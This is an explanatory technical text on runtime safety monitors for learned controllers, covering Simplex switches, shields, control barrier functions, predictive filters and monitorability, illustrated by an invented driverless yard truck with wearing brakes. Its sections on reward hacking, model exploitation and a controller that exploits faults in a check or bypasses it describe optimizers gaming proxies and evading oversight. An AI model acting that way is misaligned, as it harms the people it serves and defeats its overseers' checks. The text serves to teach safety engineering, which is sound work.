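# Detectability limits of runtime safety monitors for learned controllers

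## The controller, its objective, its model and its monitor

A runtime safety monitor watches a running machine or program and raises an alarm, or takes over, when a stated condition fails. Computer scientists call the study of such monitors runtime verification. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) present the method as a complement to model checking, in which a program explores every behaviour that a model of the system allows before the system runs. A monitor does not need such a model. It reads one execution as it unfolds, and at any moment it has only the part that has already happened.

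Monitors matter most for systems whose safety is hardest to prove in advance, and learned controllers are a leading example. A learned controller is a program, trained on data, that repeatedly chooses actions for a physical or software system. How much a monitor can detect depends heavily on the quantity the controller maximises and the model of the world it uses to plan, both of which lie partly outside the monitor.

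### From sensor to action and back

Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and motors or brakes carry it out. The next measurements contain evidence of the command's effects. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) organise their survey of robotics around this closed loop because each action changes both the world and the next observation.

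The world model sits between measurement and command and predicts what an action will lead to. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives it a general form. The system condenses its history of observations and actions into an internal state, which need not equal the physical state. Given that internal state and a candidate action, the model returns a probability distribution over the next state, the reward and any safety cost.

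A planner runs the model forward under many candidate plans and compares the results. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies a planner called model predictive path integral control. At every control step, it draws a batch of action sequences (256 in the paper's standard setting, each 20 steps long), simulates them, and adds up the reward that a learned scoring function assigns. Each sequence gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\hat{J}/\lambda)$, where $\hat{J}$ is its predicted total reward and $\lambda$ is a temperature. The planner executes the first action of the weighted average and starts again from the new state. A high temperature weights all sequences about equally, and lowering it towards zero shifts all the weight to the best-scoring sequence.

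Some controllers do not use a model while running. Engineers train them on simulated experience and install only the resulting policy, a rule that maps situations directly to actions. As Wang and colleagues point out, such a policy can keep the biases of the model that produced its experience. Those biases can therefore cause harm even after the model is no longer run.

The controller's planner maximises a measurable score, the proxy objective, which stands in for the true objective. The true objective is what the people responsible want from the system, including what nobody measures. Bakshi and Bose call a robot with such a controller "an optimizer pointed at a proxy".

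A runtime monitor is any component that observes the running system and can raise an alarm. It may inspect an action before execution or the resulting state afterwards. Many monitors are constraint checks, which test whether a stated limit holds or will hold after the proposed action. The states and actions that pass make up the permitted region. A check that can also replace a rejected action is a safety filter. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the common layout, in which an unverified controller proposes an action, a gate admits, modifies or rejects it, and a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over after a rejection. Engineers make the safety argument for the gate, so they can retrain the controller without repeating the argument. Other monitors track a warning signal such as the residual, the difference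 between a model's prediction and the subsequent sensor reading.

A monitor consists of a requirement to test, sensors, usually a model, one or more warning signals, an alarm threshold and a response. A gap in any one of these parts can let a failure through.

### A truck in a freight yard

The example here is an invented driverless truck that moves trailers between the gate and the loading docks of a freight yard. All its numbers are illustrative. Real trucks of this kind exist. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the startup Outrider was using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to maximise freight throughput at its customers' yards. The invented truck's operator rewards the controller for deliveries per hour and imposes one safety rule, that the gap to whatever is ahead must exceed the truck's stopping distance. Neither the reward nor the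 rule covers cargo damage, though the cargo's owners care about it.

The truck's world model assumes that its brakes slow it at 5 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, a truck at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop, or 10 metres at a yard speed of 10 m/s. The monitor uses the same formula and deceleration. Because shorter gaps save time, the controller settles on a gap of 11 metres. The safety margin, the distance between the present state and the point from which harm can no longer be avoided, is then 1 metre.

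As the brakes wear, they lose 0.01 m/s² of deceleration each working day. The stopping distance grows by about two centimetres a day at first. It passes 11 metres on day 46 and reaches 12.5 metres on day 100, when the brakes provide only 4 m/s². If the vehicle ahead stops instantly that day, the truck hits it at about 3.5 m/s. The world model is now an outdated model, one that fitted the truck when engineers built it but no longer does, and the monitor still computes a margin of 1 metre.

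Electropedia's entry *wear-out failure* (2015) defines the term as a failure due to "cumulative deterioration caused by the stresses imposed in use". The engineering handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* distinguishes such degradation, a drift in a parameter or a gradual loss of performance, from sudden failure, which has no prior degradation. A burst brake hose would be a sudden failure. It might reduce deceleration from 5 to 1 m/s² in an afternoon, and the drop would be evident at the next firm stop. Drifting faults are harder to notice. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025), a study of machine bearings, describes their early signals as weak and difficult to detect.

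Gradual failure is any loss of safety or usefulness, whether from worn parts or another cause, that builds up in small steps, none of which is a violation by itself. The truck breaks its rule on day 46, but that day's wear is no greater than any other day's. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists symptoms such as repeated replanning, longer task times and more frequent safety-filter activations, which can indicate a shrinking margin even when no single event counts as a failure. *BALLAST* (2026), which concerns a defence for industrial control systems, notes that gradual degradation gives operators time for maintenance and for refreshing the model. Operators can use that time only if something alerts them to the degradation.

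### Wrong objective, wrong model

The truck has two faults, and fixing one would not fix the other. Its reward counts deliveries and ignores cargo, so it would take corners fast enough to shift its loads even if its brakes and model were perfect. Its model also overestimates the brakes, which could make it follow too closely even if the reward covered everything its owners want.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the two faults matching definitions. Both concern a pair of policies whose order reverses. In reward hacking, the world behaves the same way throughout, but one reward function ranks the first policy above the second and another ranks it below. In model exploitation the reward stays the same and two models of the world disagree about the order:

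$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

where $J_T(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if the world follows model $T$.

Suppose that on day 100 $\pi$ keeps a gap of 11 metres and $\pi'$ keeps a gap of 13. Under the outdated model, neither policy ever leads to a collision, and $\pi$ delivers more. With the real brakes, $\pi$ eventually crashes the truck, which then delivers nothing, so $\pi'$ delivers more. Fast cornering is an example of reward hacking, because it yields more deliveries than gentle cornering but is worse at achieving what the owners want, however good the model is.

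Experimenters separate faults in the objective from faults in the model by making one of the two perfect. Bakshi and Bose let their planner use the true simulator, so every failure came from the scoring function. *BALLAST* instead altered the actuator parameters in the forecasting model that its safety shield relies on and left the simulated plant unchanged, so the model was the only source of error.

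In service, the two faults can occur together and compound each other. Suppose that on day 100 the planner compares gaps of 9, 11, 13 and 15 metres. The outdated model predicts a collision at 9 metres and clears the other three. Of those three, only 11 metres is actually too short. A driver picking among them at random would choose the dangerous gap one time in three. But the controller always chooses it, even without an attacker or unusual bad luck, because it takes the shortest gap that the model clears. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that inaccuracies in a learned model are "particularly problematic" inside an optimisation process, and Wang and colleagues explain that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

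Optimizing the proxy also makes the model outdated sooner, because more deliveries per hour mean more stops per hour, which wear the brakes faster. The monitor takes its braking deceleration of 5 m/s² from the same source as the controller, so when that figure is out of date, both wrongly classify the same gaps as safe.

### Misses, false alarms and delay

Many monitors reduce their observations to a single score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A miss is a real failure without a timely alarm, so an alarm after the crash still counts as a miss. A false alarm is one that sounds when nothing is wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) likens misses to type II errors in statistical testing and false alarms to type I errors. The miss rate is the share of real failures that the monitor misses, and the false alarm rate is how often the alarm sounds when nothing is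 wrong. A more sensitive threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more healthy runs.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the alarm. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitors for robots that follow verbal instructions, instead measures the time from the start of the run until the score first exceeds the threshold, averaged over the failed runs in which an alarm sounded. This average omits missed failures, so a monitor that catches only the easy ones can look fast. It also includes the time before the fault begins, which may be long.

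When a failure is gradual, the detection delay depends on when the failure is taken to start. Suppose the yard tests the truck's brakes at full force every morning and sounds an alarm when the measured deceleration is 0.5 m/s² below the model's figure. With exact measurements, the alarm sounds on day 50. The delay is about 50 days counted from the first wear, or four days counted from day 46, when the 11-metre gap became too short. Either way, the truck has driven unsafely for four days. A threshold of 0.3 m/s² would trigger the alarm on day 30, more than two weeks before the gap becomes too short. But a wet test strip might reduce the deceleration by the same amount and set off the alarm even when the brakes are sound.

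### Three ways for a failure to be undetectable

People call a failure undetectable for three different reasons. It is useful to distinguish them throughout, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Some requirements concern an endless future, and no finite record can show that the system has broken them. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "every request is eventually granted". A monitor with three possible verdicts (satisfied, violated and inconclusive) always returns inconclusive for this rule, because any finite record can continue in a way that fulfils the rule or in a way that breaks it. If the yard's rule is that every trailer eventually reaches its dock, a trailer that has stood at the gate for a month has not yet broken it. Better sensors don't help, but a deadline does, because a monitor with a clock can detect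 when a trailer has failed to reach its dock within, for example, two hours.

Other failures do not change the sensor readings at all. Bollig describes a system that shows the observer the same symbol at every step whether or not a hidden error has occurred, so observing it for longer never reveals the error. Any monitor can face this problem, because it computes its verdict from sensor reports and has no access to the true state. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a landing aircraft whose monitor has only the perceived positions of the vehicles on the ground.

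Routine stops in the yard need perhaps 2 m/s². Worn brakes can still supply that if the truck's low-level control presses them harder, so a monitor that records only speed and gap receives the same readings from a worn truck as from a new one. This hardly matters with 20 metres of clear road, where both trucks may drive on, but at 11 metres only the worn truck has to slow down. Wan and colleagues single out this case, where states that look alike require different safe decisions. A brake-pressure sensor or one hard test stop could tell the two trucks apart. Cargo damage can go undetected in the same way, because a crushed pallet and an intact one can leave identical records if there is no sensor on the load. Even with that sensor, someone would still have to write a rule about pallet damage.

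Evidence can also arrive too late. In another of Bollig's examples, every error eventually produces a visible signal, but the wait has no upper limit. Even a very short wait can be too long, as in the truck example. During an emergency stop on day 100, the wheel sensors reveal within a fraction of a second that the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. The alarm is correct but too late, because the truck began braking 11 metres from the obstacle and needed 12.5 metres to stop.

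Some definitions of detection therefore include the time left to act. For faulty sensors in networks of machines, *Coordination and Control of Distributed Discrete Event Systems under Actuator and Sensor Faults* (2017) requires the observer to establish the fault before any unsafe behaviour and early enough that some available action can still prevent the harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, define a robot's recoverability horizon as the last checkpoint in a run at which at least one available intervention still succeeds with a chosen probability. The horizon depends on which interventions are available and how much time the task has left. With brakes alone, the truck had passed its horizon before the emergency stop began. An empty lane to steer into might have extended the horizon by a few tenths of a second.

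## How a runtime constraint check works and what it guarantees

A constraint check prevents harm only if it rejects a dangerous action while a safe one is still available, so testing whether the limit holds now is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the limit because it has not hit the wall, but it cannot brake in time. The tutorial distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the limit now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controls can keep satisfying it indefinitely.

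For a vehicle heading straight at a fixed obstacle, the edge of the safe set is the highest speed from which the vehicle can still stop in time, $\sqrt{2ad}$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $a$ is the braking deceleration. The yard truck's stopping distance, $v^2/(2a)$, is the same formula solved for distance. Simplex, shields, control barrier functions and predictive filters are designed to keep a system inside its safe set, but they differ in how they represent the set and how abruptly they act at its edge.

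### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor operates a switch between an unverified primary controller and the fallback controller. At each step, the monitor uses a model to predict the next state from the current state and the primary controller's proposed action. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the switch passes the proposed action through unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the fallback controller's action to the motors or brakes.

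Suppose the yard truck, with new brakes, is driving at 10 m/s towards a parked trailer 11.8 metres away, and its filter makes a decision every tenth of a second (illustrative numbers again). Braking at 5 m/s², the truck needs 10 metres to stop. The engineers have added a 1-metre buffer, so at this speed the filter requires an 11-metre gap, the same gap the controller keeps behind other vehicles. The controller proposes to hold its speed, which would leave the truck 10.8 metres from the trailer at the next decision, 0.2 metres short of the required gap. The filter rejects the proposal and brakes at full force. If it keeps braking, the truck stops 1.8 metres from the trailer.

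A short induction proves that such a switch keeps the system in the safe set, assuming it starts there. If the proposal passes, the next state is in the set because the monitor has just checked it. If the fallback controller acts, the next state is in the set because the designers have already shown that this controller keeps the system there. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* for a safe set that a neural network has learned and a formal verifier has then checked. They tested the filter on a small autonomous racing car on a real, previously unseen circuit and recorded no safety violations.

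Computing the safe set in advance can be intractable for complicated machines, so some monitors simulate the fallback controller from the predicted next state. They accept the proposal if the simulated run respects the limit throughout and ends in a condition the designers know to be safe, such as standstill. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters works in a similar way, with a human pilot as the primary controller. It activates when the predicted recovery path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues report that a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

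Its designers also had to decide how late to intervene. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They were very concerned about false alarms, and one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

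Hobbs and colleagues warn that a hard switch, a filter that can only choose between the proposal and the fallback, may also act abruptly and wear out the actuators. The yard truck's fallback is full braking, so every intervention would add to the brake wear that eventually makes its model wrong.

### Shields: computing the allowed actions in advance

Shields suit systems with finitely many states and actions, such as a yard that engineers have divided into cells. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains how to build one. The inputs are a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time, and a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. An algorithm turns these into a game against the environment, then finds every action that leaves the controller able to avoid a violation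 forever, whatever the environment does. The output is a list of allowed actions for each state. At a junction in the yard, for example, the list would omit "advance" if another vehicle could enter the same cell in the same step.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put the shield. It can go before the controller, where it removes unsafe actions from the options, or after the controller, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

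In some environments, chance can make any action unsafe, so absolute safety is impossible. A probabilistic shield then blocks an action if its chance of staying safe, calculated from a model of the environment, is too low. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies shields with various risk thresholds to small grid worlds, including one with slippery floors and lava. Its software generates the model from the simulated environment with a single command, so users don't have to write or inspect it. This is reasonable when the controller runs only in the simulator, but a model of physical equipment, such as the brakes in a yard, requires measurements.

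Large environments need long computations and huge tables. One alternative is to analyse only the next few steps while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues point out that this method has no worst-case limit on its computing time, so it suits systems that can safely wait for an answer.

### Control barrier functions: the nearest allowed action

A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the truck facing a parked trailer,

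$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} - 1,$$

which is the distance that would remain after a full stop, less the 1-metre buffer. The filter allows an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

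The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The result is the allowed action nearest to the proposal, so a proposal that already satisfies the condition passes unchanged. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control, in which a car with limited braking tries to hold a chosen speed but must keep its distance from the car ahead.

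When the truck is 11.8 metres from the trailer, $h$ is 0.8 metres. If $\alpha(h) = 10h$ per second, $h$ may fall at no more than 8 m/s. Holding speed would reduce it at 10 m/s, so the truck must brake. Braking at $b$ m/s² shortens the stopping distance as the truck slows, so $\dot h = -v(1 - b/a)$. At 10 m/s, the smallest $b$ that meets the condition is 1 m/s², and the filter applies only that much, whereas the Simplex switch applied the full 5 m/s². As $h$ approaches zero, the required deceleration rises to 5 m/s². Engineers can make the filter act earlier by choosing a smaller coefficient in $\alpha$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, it would begin to brake 16 metres from the trailer instead of 12.

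*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the main theorem. If every state has an available action that satisfies the condition, then under mild technical assumptions any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the system in the safe set. The condition also drives the system back if noise or modelling error pushes it slightly outside, as long as the actuators have strength to spare. The truck has none at the edge of the safe set, because it is already braking as hard as it can. If it lost half of its one-metre buffer there, it would still stop short of the trailer, but it could not brake harder to regain the lost distance.

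*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a version of this filter on a modified F-16. To avoid heavy computation on a complex aircraft model, this version skips the optimisation and blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, which gets more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot was human, but the result is still relevant to learned controllers because the filter uses only the command and the aircraft's state.

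### Predictive filters: a backup plan for every action

A predictive safety filter approves an action only after finding a sequence of later actions that would keep the system safe. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter receives the current state and the proposed action, then searches for a sequence of $N$ actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. All the predicted states and actions must respect the limits, and the last state must lie in a terminal set, a region in which a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter outputs the first action and repeats the search at the next step.

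The truck's plan must end at a standstill at least 1 metre from the trailer. Stopping from 10 m/s takes two seconds, or 20 steps, so a horizon of 25 steps is long enough. The first action in the plan is then to brake at about 1 m/s², which agrees with the barrier function. With a horizon of 10 steps, no plan could bring the truck to a standstill, so the filter would reject every action even on an empty road.

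The search can also fail partway through a run, even if it succeeded a moment earlier. Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm then falls back on the rest of the last successful plan, which still leads to the terminal set. If the model is exact, one successful search at the start is therefore enough to protect the system from then on. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits so that the plan leaves room for a tube of possible paths around the predicted one. The true path stays inside the tube with a probability the designer chooses.

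### A guarantee for any controller

A learned controller may find and exploit any error in a check, so a guarantee that holds only for well-behaved controllers has limited value. Wan and colleagues proved conditions under which a guarantee holds regardless of what the controller optimises. Their Theorem 1 concerns viable actions, which keep the system within the stated limit and leave the fallback controller able to take over afterwards. At each step the check outputs a set of admitted actions, and if the controller chooses an action outside this set, the fallback takes over.

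The theorem requires that every action the check could admit is viable and that the controller can reach the actuators only through the check. Checking candidates individually does not meet the first condition, because a controller that retries after each rejection gets more chances to find a wrongly admitted action.

For a single step, the highest probability with which any controller can get a nonviable proposal executed equals the probability that the admitted set is faulty, meaning that it contains a nonviable action. Only proposals in the admitted set can reach the actuators, so the system can execute a nonviable proposal only when the set is faulty. The theorem allows for controllers that know the true state and can read the admitted set, so the worst of them will propose a nonviable action whenever the set contains one.

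Wan and colleagues then extend the result to a run of $T$ steps. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be an upper bound on the probability that the set is faulty at step $t$, and let $\eta$ be the risk that the safety case made at design time is wrong, for example because the fallback controller fails in a situation where it was supposed to work. Then, for every controller,

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_t + \eta.$$

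If the design-time case holds and no admitted set is faulty, every step either executes a viable action or hands over to a working fallback, and no violation can occur. A violation therefore requires the design-time case to fail or at least one admitted set to be faulty, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures. The bound does not depend on the controller, so it holds even if the owners replace the controller during a run. A bad controller causes more rejections and more time under the fallback.

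The sum can still become large. At ten decisions a second, the truck's filter makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. A one-in-a-million risk at each decision gives a bound of about 29 per cent for the shift, before adding $\eta$. Wan and colleagues avoid this accumulation with a check that keeps a set of possible states. The set contains the true state at every step of the run, except with total probability $\Gamma$. A fixed calculation then admits only actions that are viable in every state in the set. The bound becomes $\Gamma + \eta$, however many decisions the run contains. Poor sensors widen the set, so fewer actions pass and the truck moves more slowly.

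The no-bypass condition rules out shortcuts such as waiving the check whenever the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reported high confidence could then send any command to the brakes unchecked, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

### The design in aviation

Aviation already has a standard for separating an unverified controller from a verified check, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It applies to aircraft with functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, and ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving such a function safe at design time. Hobbs and colleagues describe its architecture as following Simplex, with the option of several recovery functions, such as one to avoid the ground and another to avoid other aircraft. According to AI Standards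 Hub's summary of its scope (2021), the parts of the runtime assurance system must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets. Developers therefore have to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions.

The standard grew out of work at NASA. According to the agency's slides, ASTM formed a working group to capture NASA's design and published the first version in October 2017. The slides record the Federal Aviation Administration's reaction as "You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy".

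*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a design, based on the standard, for monitoring a neural network that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft along the runway's centre line. The monitor reads the network's output and other signals, typically once or ten times a second. If it detects a serious violation, it can switch to a simpler method of navigation or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. One of its rules raises an alarm only when a large heading error lasts for about ten seconds, so that brief dropouts do not trigger it.

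### What every guarantee presupposes

All these guarantees are conditional. They presuppose enough time to act, a working fallback, a known state, a valid model and a correct limit.

Könighofer and colleagues observe that the world keeps moving while a check computes, so delay matters. At 10 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds carries the truck 1 metre further, which uses up its entire buffer. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a truck that starts to respond at a gap of 11 metres needs 12 metres to stop and hits the trailer, even with perfect brakes.

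The fallback must be able to reach a safe condition from wherever it takes over. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aeroplane's designers may have to provide a safe circle for it to fly instead. The truck's fallback depends on the same brakes that the model describes, so a worn brake makes the prediction less reliable and the fallback less effective.

The check also depends on an accurate estimate of the system's state. If the distance sensor reads half a metre too long, the truck loses half its buffer before the filter acts. Hobbs and colleagues give a worse example, in which a faulty navigation system could make the F-16's automatic recovery roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore made the recovery unavailable whenever a supporting subsystem fails. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on any check whose sensors cannot tell certain states apart.

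The proofs themselves require a valid model. Clement and colleagues assume that, throughout the certified region, the network they verified predicts exactly what the real car does under its fallback controller. Barrier functions and predictive filters likewise rely on equations for the machine's motion. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make a predictive filter fail, and they add a recovery mechanism for such cases. The truck's worn brakes are one such deviation.

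Finally, people have to choose the right limit, because the mathematics does not determine it. In simulated taxi runs, He and colleagues varied how far the aircraft could stray from the centre line before a run counted as a failure. With the same steering network throughout, almost every run failed at 30 feet, about half failed at 40 feet, and all succeeded at 50 feet. A limit that is too loose could let the aircraft leave the runway without an alarm. Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. If separate checks handle the two dangers, the aircraft might cross the boundary while avoiding the ground, so someone has to decide in advance which limit should give way.

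## Which requirements can be checked on a running system

Engineers can set a limit only for a requirement that has one. The yard's operator might want four things from the truck:

- **Gap rule:** the gap to whatever is ahead never falls below the limit for the truck's speed.
- **Clearing rule:** every blocked route eventually clears.
- **Ten-minute rule:** every blocked route clears within ten minutes.
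- **Damage rule:** cargo damage is no worse than it would have been under the previous controller.

Even with perfect sensors, the record of a run can settle some of these rules and not others.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that satisfy a requirement. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

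$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_{i}\,\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. The gap rule is a safety property. If the gap is too short at 14:03, nothing the truck does at 14:04 can undo the violation. Lasting compliance is impossible to prove in the same way, because a violation could follow a year of perfect driving.

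A liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens. Every finite record $\alpha$ then has at least one continuation that satisfies the requirement:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

The clearing rule and the rule that every trailer eventually reaches its dock are both liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that any finite execution can still be extended to satisfy.

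"Safety" and "liveness" are technical terms that do not indicate how much harm is at stake. For example, "no blue pallets on Mondays" is a safety property, while "every injured worker eventually gets help" is a liveness property.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose the truck must stay in its marked lane until it reaches the dock, and must eventually reach it. A monitor can catch the truck leaving the lane early, but it can't catch the truck never arriving. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains $P$, written $\bar P$. It consists of the runs that never reach a point after which $P$ can no longer be satisfied. The liveness part excludes only the runs that are in $\bar P$ but not in $P$, which violate the requirement without ever reaching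 such a point. A monitor that waits for proof of a violation can therefore enforce at most $\bar P$, and misses every run that the liveness part excludes.

Adding a deadline makes such a rule checkable by turning it into a safety property, because once a blockage has lasted more than ten minutes, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the same change for access to shared computers, where the requirement that nobody waits forever becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum wait.

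### When a verdict remains possible

Monitorability concerns whether watching a run can ever produce a verdict on a requirement. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define three kinds of finite record. After a bad prefix, every continuation violates the requirement, and after a good prefix, every continuation satisfies it. After an ugly prefix, no further observation can produce either verdict, so there is no reason to keep monitoring. Following a definition by Pnueli and Zaks, they call a requirement monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

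The clearing rule fails this test from the start, because even the empty record is an ugly prefix. Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a widely used collection of specification patterns, and 44 of the monitors could only return "inconclusive".

The class of monitorable requirements is wider than the safety properties, because monitorability means only that a verdict always remains possible. A finite record can confirm some of these requirements, such as "the truck visits dock 4 at least once", but may neither confirm nor refute others. Suppose the truck may wait in its bay or use the slow lane until it gets clearance, but must stay in its bay forever if clearance never comes. Clearance would satisfy the rule for good, and entering the fast lane without clearance would break it for good. A truck that circles in the slow lane forever without clearance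 also breaks the rule, but the monitor never raises an alarm because clearance could still come.

Definitions of monitorability differ in strictness. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, give the example "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". This requirement is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition because a failure could always still occur, which would show that the requirement was violated. It is not monitorable under stricter definitions, including Schneider's, because a system that never fails and never succeeds violates the requirement without a monitor being able to detect it.

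Pnueli and Zaks's definition can be read in two ways. The stronger reading, used by Bauer and colleagues, requires a verdict to stay reachable throughout the run. The weaker reading requires only that some record leads to a verdict. Consider the rule that the truck passes a brake test at start-up and every blocked route eventually clears. This rule satisfies only the weaker reading, because a failed test gives a verdict at once, but no verdict is possible after a successful test.

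Aceto and colleagues conclude that monitorability is a spectrum, with more requirements counting as monitorable when the monitor has to guarantee less. At the weakest end, where verdicts only have to be correct, every requirement is monitorable, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is never wrong. Weak guarantees can be enough for a best-effort search for bugs, but a check on the inputs of a critical component needs a monitor that catches every violation. A requirement can be called monitorable even if no such monitor exists for it.

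### Preventing a violation

Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor cannot use information about the program's future steps or its other possible runs. It also cannot allow a violation that later steps might repair, because the program might end first. Schneider proved that every rule these monitors can enforce is a safety property.

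A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties, including the ten-minute rule. If it stops the truck's controller, time keeps passing and the route stays blocked. Schneider points out that a rule that counts execution steps instead of seconds is enforceable. At ten decisions a second, ten minutes is 6,000 steps. The monitor could halt the controller just before the last step, and the rule would never be broken, but the route would still be blocked. The yard needs an early alarm and somebody who can clear the route. If clearing takes four minutes, the alarm must sound by minute six.

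Terminating a program does not immediately stop the vehicle it controls, since a truck at 10 m/s keeps rolling. A safety filter can brake instead, but Schneider regards replacing the controller's action as not materially different from termination, so it does not extend enforcement beyond safety properties.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold actions back and release them later. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such a monitor as an edit automaton. Its output must always obey the rule, and it must leave a run that already obeys the rule unchanged. When the program attempts a doubtful action, the automaton withholds it but lets the program continue as if the action had happened. If later actions make the whole sequence acceptable, the automaton releases the sequence, much as a database commits a transaction.

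Suppose the yard's booking software must follow every gate release with a dock assignment. An edit automaton can hold the release entry until the assignment arrives, then write both. A monitor that can only halt the software must allow or refuse the release entry immediately. If it allows the entry, the software may crash before assigning a dock. If it refuses, it blocks the release even if a dock assignment would have followed.

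Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every renewal property, provided that doing nothing satisfies the property and a program can decide whether a finite run does. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. On such a run, the automaton therefore keeps reaching points at which it can release the actions it has withheld. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

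The requirement "every opened resource is eventually closed" does not qualify in general. With a single resource, the automaton can release at each closing. But a program with two resources may always open one before closing the other. Every resource is then eventually closed, yet after the start they are never all closed at once, so the automaton can never release anything. The clearing rule has the same problem in a yard with two routes if one always becomes blocked before the other clears.

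Ligatti and colleagues warn that an edit automaton cannot pretend to perform an action that needs an outside response, such as an email whose reply the program awaits, or one whose effect depends on its timing. In the yard, a brake command released a second late has a different effect, and the monitor cannot stop a fallen pallet from blocking a route.

### A comparison with a run that never happened

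The damage rule is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because no run satisfies or violates it on its own. Suppose the truck damages three pallets on Tuesday. The rule holds if the previous controller would have damaged five with the same trailers in the same rain, and fails if it would have damaged one. Tuesday's record is the same in both cases, so neither a deadline nor a sensor on every pallet would make the rule checkable.

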